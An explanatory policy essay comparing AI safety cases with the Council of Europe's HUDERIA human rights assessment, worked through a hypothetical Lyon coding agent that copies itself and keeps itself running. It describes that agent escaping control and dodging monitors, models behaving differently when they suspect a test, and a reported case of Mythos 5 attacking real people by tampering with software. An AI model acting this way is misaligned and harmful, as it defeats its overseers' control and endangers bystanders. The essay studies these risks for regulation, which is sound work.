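A safety case has four parts, according to Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*:

1. The scope describes the system and the conditions under which the argument holds, such as who can use the model and for how long.
2. The objective is the top claim, that the risk is below some acceptable level. In a sample case, Buhl and colleagues call a risk unacceptable if a model has a 1 in 10 million chance or more per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people.
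3. The argument breaks the top claim into smaller claims that would together make it true.
4. The evidence supports the smallest claims with test results, outside experts' reports and the like.

The developer writes the safety case, somebody else reviews it, and a board or regulator decides whether the project goes ahead. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. The developer has to explain why following good practices makes the system safe, not just list them.

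British nuclear regulation formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). In other industries, safety mostly meant following detailed design rules, until a series of accidents suggested that companies could follow the rules without thinking about what might go wrong. In 1988 explosions on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people, and from 1992 Britain required offshore operators to produce safety cases. Safety cases also spread to aviation, and by 2014 about three-quarters of British military aircraft had one drawn up in the same standard notation, which uses a diagram to link each claim to its evidence.

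AI developers became interested in safety cases much more recently. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety policies, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) made them a research topic in 2024. In the simplest kind for AI, an "inability argument", the developer argues that a model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried. That argument stops working as models become more capable. The developer then has to show that its safeguards would stop the model, or that the model wouldn't try.

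### How HUDERIA works

The most detailed official method for a human rights assessment of AI is the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026). The Alan Turing Institute in London drafted the original proposal, and a Council of Europe committee adopted the method in November 2024. Governments and companies can use all of it, part of it or none of it, because it has no legal force. It has four stages:

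1. In the risk analysis, a team describes the system, identifies the people it may affect and works through a list of risk factors. It then decides whether a fuller assessment is necessary.
2. The team consults some of those people, especially those who are most exposed or have the least influence over the system.
3. For each right and each group, the team judges how probable the harm is and how severe, using much the same three measures of severity as the UN Guiding Principles (scale, scope and reversibility).
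4. The team writes a plan. It should avoid the harm if possible, then reduce it, then restore people to their earlier position, and compensate them only if nothing else works.

The team repeats the exercise as the system or its surroundings change.

Early on, the team also answers HUDERIA's "zero questions" about whether to build the system at all, such as whether an existing tool would solve the problem with less risk. A safety case can be excellent without showing that anyone needs the system.

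### One agent, two documents

Suppose a company in Lyon has trained a coding agent that can sometimes replicate autonomously. In a sealed test network, the agent copied itself to another machine and kept itself running in 30 of 100 attempts. The company wants its own engineers to use the agent for a year, with internet access, before deciding whether to sell it.

The safety team can't use an inability argument, because the agent has already shown that it can copy itself. The team borrows the sample threshold from Buhl and colleagues and writes the following case.

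| Part of the case | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| Scope | This version of the agent, used by the company's engineers for one year |
| Top claim | The chance that it causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below 1 in 10 million |
| Sub-claim 1 | The agent will rarely try to copy itself. Evidence: it never tried in 30,000 ordinary test tasks |
| Sub-claim 2 | Monitors will stop it if it does try. Evidence: they caught 490 of 500 staged attempts |
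| Sub-claim 3 | Engineers could shut down an escaped copy before it did serious harm. Evidence: one successful drill |

A reviewer could check whether the evidence supports the top claim. Statisticians have a rule of thumb that if something hasn't happened in *n* trials, its rate could still be as high as 3 divided by *n*. Here that is 3 in 30,000, or 1 in 10,000. If the agent carries out a million tasks during the year, it might try to copy itself as many as 100 times, and because the monitors miss 2 percent of attempts, two copies might escape. The top claim would then be true only if each escape had less than a 1 in 20 million chance of killing 1,000 people. A single drill can't show that.

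The reviewer should therefore reject the case or ask for a stronger safeguard, such as cutting off the agent's internet access. The problem is easy to see because the case connects the tests to a claim. The 490 successes might have looked reassuring in a long report that only described the tests.

The human rights team starts by identifying the people who could be affected, including the engineers whose messages the agent can read, the owners of servers it might break into, and patients in hospitals that rely on those servers. Following the Council of Europe's guidance, the team also considers whether the effects could be local, national or global, and how long they could last. For systems that make decisions affecting people's rights, the guidance suggests constraints that stop a system from "autonomously exceeding its intended scope", a phrase that fairly describes what went wrong in the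 Medicare breach. The team's assessment might look like this.

| Possible harm | Scale | Scope | Reversibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reads engineers' private messages | Moderate | 400 employees | Partial | High |
| An escaped copy disables a hospital network | Grave | Hundreds of patients | None for those who die | Low |
| Copies spread and nobody can shut them down | Anything up to extinction | Possibly everyone | Possibly none | Experts disagree |

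The privacy problem wouldn't appear in the safety case because it wouldn't kill 1,000 people, and the hospital might not appear either. The human rights team could also plan for what happens afterwards, for instance by promising to warn the owner of any compromised server within a day and by buying insurance to compensate patients. The zero questions might also lead the team to ask whether the engineers need an agent that can copy itself, or whether last year's model would be enough. Either team could recommend that the company disconnect the agent from the internet.

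The two documents differ most in the standard they apply and in who can challenge the result.

| | Safety case | HUDERIA assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Is the agent safe enough for this use? | Whose rights could the agent harm, and how badly? |
| Evidence | Tests, security audits, monitoring records, expert judgement | The same records, plus the views and circumstances of affected people |
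| Standard | A level of acceptable risk, stated in advance | Severity and probability, combined however the team chooses |
| Usual author | The developer | The developer, or an organisation using the system |
| Who can contest it | The reviewer, and a regulator if the law provides for one | Affected people, if the team consults them |

Neither a human rights impact assessment nor a safety case gives a resident of Lyon a right to object. She might never see the safety case, since it would contain details that could help someone steal the model. HUDERIA encourages publishing the assessment's findings, but lets the team decide whether to consult her. If the agent harmed her, she would have to rely on ordinary law, though her lawyer would ask the court for both documents.

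### The risk to one person

The sample threshold in the Lyon case came from a research paper, but Britain has official limits for industrial risk, which came out of a long argument about nuclear power. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into a proposed reactor at Sizewell in Suffolk, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on how much risk was tolerable. He thought "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk". HSE later extended its approach beyond nuclear power in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*.

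The limit for a member of the public is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year. Water Power Magazine's *Table 3* lists this figure as the regulator's criterion for large industrial plants. Above the limit, a company must reduce the risk "almost irrespective of cost", according to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*. Below it, the company must still make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) by reducing it until any further improvement would cost grossly more than it was worth. Below about 1 in a million per year, following established good practice is usually enough.

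The risk of extinction from AI is simple to compare with this limit. Suppose the chance of extinction over the next ten years is 1 percent, spread evenly.

1. If *p* is the chance in any one year, the chance of getting through all ten years is (1 − *p*)^10, which must equal 0.99.
2. Solving for *p* gives 0.001005, or about 1 in 1,000 per year.
3. Extinction would kill everyone, so each living person's chance of dying in it is the same as the chance that it happens.
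4. A risk of 1 in 1,000 is ten times the limit of 1 in 10,000.

The Anthropic employee who put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent was estimating a risk of more than 1 in 100 per year. A chemical plant that posed this risk to its neighbours would have to reduce it at almost any cost or close, because it is over 100 times the limit of 1 in 10,000 per year. To meet that limit, the risk of extinction over ten years would have to be no more than about 0.1 percent.

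The calculation concerns the risk to one living person, so it doesn't need Bostrom's 10^16 future lives, and it applies a rule that Britain already uses for factories. That makes it the easiest way to put extinction risk in terms a human rights lawyer would recognise. It wouldn't give anyone victim status, because everyone faces the same risk.

The weakest part is the 1 percent figure, which is a judgement. The limit also normally applies to a single plant, so ten AI companies that each contributed a tenth of the risk could each claim to meet it.

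A limit on individual risk also does not account for how many people die at once. A 1 in 10,000 chance per year of killing everyone would be just within the limit, yet it amounts to a 1 percent chance of extinction every century. HSE has a separate criterion for large accidents, which treats a chance of more than 1 in 5,000 per year of killing 50 or more people as intolerable. Lowering that limit in proportion to the number of deaths would put it at about 1 in 820 billion per year for 8.2 billion deaths. HSE did not design the criterion for this purpose, and no one could show that any technology met so low a limit, but the calculation suggests that the individual limit is far too high for extinction.

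Feakins and colleagues point out that if an existential catastrophe is infinitely severe, a risk assessment would seem to forbid anything with even a negligible chance of causing one. They suggest that the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") principle helps, because it lets a company stop when the cost of further precautions would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. This may not work, since no cost looks disproportionate next to an infinite harm. In practice, a government would have to set an upper limit on the probability first and use ALARP only for risks below it.

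### When the developer writes the case

A developer knows its model better than anyone else, but it also wants to use or sell it. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer had recently finished a safety case for the aircraft. In 2009 an official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people responsible assumed that an aircraft with decades of service must be safe anyway.

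Engineers use the term "paper safety" for a document that confirms what its writers already believed. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

Feakins and colleagues think AI safety cases are especially vulnerable because they start too late. A developer typically trains a model, tests it, and then argues that it is safe because the tests found nothing alarming. Aircraft engineers also test their planes, but they argue mainly from the decisions they made during design. Feakins and colleagues sketch a safety case whose top claim is that a frontier system doesn't lead to catastrophic impact, and they support it with evidence from development, deployment and the period afterwards. The Lyon company would have to explain, for example, what it did during training to discourage the agent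 from copying itself.

Whoever writes a safety case also decides which dangers to include. One influential proposal for AI covers only harms that cause "billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths". Feakins and colleagues ask whether a known flaw in a model becomes a hazard only when it reaches that level, and who decides. Someone must also decide whether to accept the risk left after all the precautions, and in engineering this is the "risk owner". At the Lyon company the risk owner would be a manager, but most of the people who might die would be outside the company.

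### Evidence from a model that suspects a test

Every claim in the Lyon case relies on tests, and tests of AI are getting harder to interpret. Developers "cannot yet guarantee that these systems will always behave as intended", according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many properties that help monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than they had expected. That would undermine the second sub-claim, because a monitor that catches 98 percent of attempts by this year's model might catch a much smaller share of attempts by the next one.

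A different problem with the first sub-claim is that the agent may have behaved well because it recognised the test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the pseudonymous blogger cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of the transcripts from an automated audit, the model's internal workings suggested that it was treating the situation as a test and letting that affect a substantive choice. Cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether this made the model behave better or worse.

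*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions for correct and incorrect descriptions. So a developer can't assume that models behave best when tested, but it also can't treat 30,000 clean results as a random sample of what the agent will do when an engineer uses it.

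Developers may be tempted to dismiss bad results for the same reason. In July 2026, during one of AISI's own tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task by tampering with software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when a model seems to think nothing is real. A reviewer in Lyon should insist on that rule, because otherwise the company could explain away any test the agent failed.

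### Harm without numbers

A human rights assessment of the agent would rely on many of the same tests, and it has weaknesses of its own. Such assessments seldom put numbers on a risk. The Council of Europe lets assessors choose how to combine severity and probability, whether with a formula, a colour-coded chart or a discussion. Two honest teams could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the Lyon agent without breaking a rule. The lack of numbers hardly matters for discrimination in a welfare office, where nobody needs to know whether the chance of harm is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10 million, but an assessment of extinction risk depends almost entirely on that difference.

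The method also lets a team stop after the first stage if it decides that the effects it has found are "insignificant or unlikely". This limits the paperwork for low-risk systems, such as a chatbot that recommends library books. But companies usually consider the most extreme risks unlikely, so the Lyon team could stop before anybody had looked closely at autonomous replication.

Much of HUDERIA is about identifying groups that would suffer more than others, such as children, minorities and people on low incomes. This is sensible for most AI systems, because designers often overlook these people. But extinction would affect every group equally, so a team that looks mainly for unequal effects could miss it. The questions about global reach and future people let a team include extinction, but a hurried team could answer "global" without examining the risk further.

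Under HUDERIA, the initial decision about whether to go ahead also involves weighing the benefits against the risks, although the UN Guiding Principles don't allow benefits to offset risks in this way. The decision also involves checking whether the use is incompatible with human rights. Even so, a company that expected its agent to speed up medical research could easily convince itself that the benefits outweighed the risks, whereas it would find a fixed limit on risk much harder to argue with.

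### What the laws ask for

The EU AI Act requires both kinds of document, but from different organisations. Article 27 requires public bodies, and some private ones such as banks that score borrowers, to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use certain high-risk systems. They must identify the groups likely to suffer harm and explain how people can complain. This duty was due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it until as late as December 2027.

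Developers of the most capable general-purpose models don't have to write that assessment. If they sign the code of practice, they send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. In it they explain why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, give the safety margins, and describe what would make the justification no longer hold. This is very close to a safety case, but each company sets its own criteria for what is acceptable, so the code has no equivalent of Britain's 1 in 10,000.

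The Act's definition of systemic risk includes effects on fundamental rights as well as on public health and safety. An explanatory passage says that the rules for general-purpose models shouldn't apply to a model that a company uses only internally, provided it isn't essential to a product and "the rights of natural persons are not affected". The Lyon company might claim this exemption for its year of internal use. That claim would be hard to defend for an agent that can get outside the company's systems and break into a hospital's, and the company would probably need something like a human rights assessment to support it.

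California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, takes the safety approach. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. Evading the control of its developer or user is one of three ways a model can contribute. The others are giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, and acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would be a serious crime such as murder if a person did it.

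The thirty deaths in the Nairobi blackout wouldn't on their own count as a catastrophe under SB 53. The developer would still have to report them, because the law separately covers a loss of control that causes death or injury. Large developers must also send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which would cover an agent like the one that broke into the Medicare portal. But they don't need anyone's approval before releasing a model, and only the state's attorney general can sue to collect the law's fines.

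The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, takes the human rights approach. States must identify, assess and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, taking account of how severe and likely the effects are. HUDERIA is one way to do this. Under article 16(4), each state must also "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights.

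Campaigners could use article 16(4), but it only requires a state to consider a ban, and the state itself judges which uses are incompatible. The article also refers to "uses", so a government could argue that it doesn't cover training a model. The convention also excludes research and development, unless testing could interfere with human rights. As with the EU's exemption for internal models, anyone who wants to regulate a laboratory would have to show that an experiment might affect somebody's rights.

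The signatories listed by LexBlog include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada and the EU, but not China. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe members, and it did not have enough by the end of 2025. It gives states considerable freedom in how they deal with private companies and creates no court to hear complaints.

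### An early attempt to combine the two

Four researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to combine both approaches in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022), a set of recommendations for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which was preparing a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. The paper recommended that companies include catastrophic risks in their impact assessments, and identify and reduce harm to human rights as part of the same process.

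They gave two reasons for combining these tasks. First, harm to individuals can add up to a catastrophe, for example if many organisations rely on the same model and it fails everywhere at once. Second, catastrophes often hurt disadvantaged people most. Both are good reasons in the case of floods, pandemics and a blackout in Nairobi, but the second doesn't apply to extinction.

Barrett and colleagues' most useful suggestion concerns risks that nobody can calculate. They aimed for steps that a company could measure if possible and otherwise at least document, so that an auditor could check whether it had taken them. This fits the legal idea of due diligence. They also note that courts and insurers may expect companies to follow voluntary guidance as part of taking due care. A developer that ignored such guidance might therefore have trouble defending itself after an accident, even if no statute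 required it to comply.

For the Lyon agent, a combined assessment could start with HUDERIA's list of affected people and use it to choose the hazards in the safety case. The safety case would then include a separate claim about the hospital, with its own evidence. The safety team would have to say how likely the worst outcomes were, and the human rights team who could complain and what they would receive. This would take longer than either document alone, but probably not much longer, because both teams need the same tests.

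### Whether a safety case is enough for the state

Under the European Court of Human Rights' ruling on the Istanbul rubbish tip, France must license and supervise dangerous activities. It could probably meet much of that duty for frontier AI by requiring safety cases, since it already does something similar for chemical plants, such as those south of Lyon. The EU's Seveso directive requires operators of the most hazardous sites to give the authorities a safety report. Officials must inspect those sites and stop them from operating if their precautions are seriously deficient, and people nearby are entitled to information.

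A law would need to do more than require AI companies to file a document. The government would need reviewers who could test the model themselves and refuse permission. It would also have to set the acceptable level of risk, after the kind of public discussion Layfield wanted, because a company shouldn't decide how much danger other people must live with. The duty would have to begin before training and cover internal use. Since the Court emphasised the public's right to information, the company would have to publish a version of the safety case without the dangerous details. A human rights assessment would help by identifying who needs to be told and who should have a chance to object.

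Such a law would also put the burden of proof on the company, because it wouldn't get a licence unless it convinced the reviewer. International courts have been unwilling to put the burden there. Human rights law allows states to use this method but probably doesn't require them to.

The most capable models may not have a convincing safety case. If developers can't guarantee how their systems will behave, an honest reviewer might have to refuse all of them, and the government would come under great pressure to lower the standard. A European court would give the government some latitude. But if officials licensed the Lyon agent after their own reviewer had rejected the company's argument, and the agent then killed patients in a hospital, they couldn't claim that nobody had warned them. Not asking for safety cases at all wouldn't protect the government either, because the duty to protect life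 also covers dangers that officials ought to have known about.
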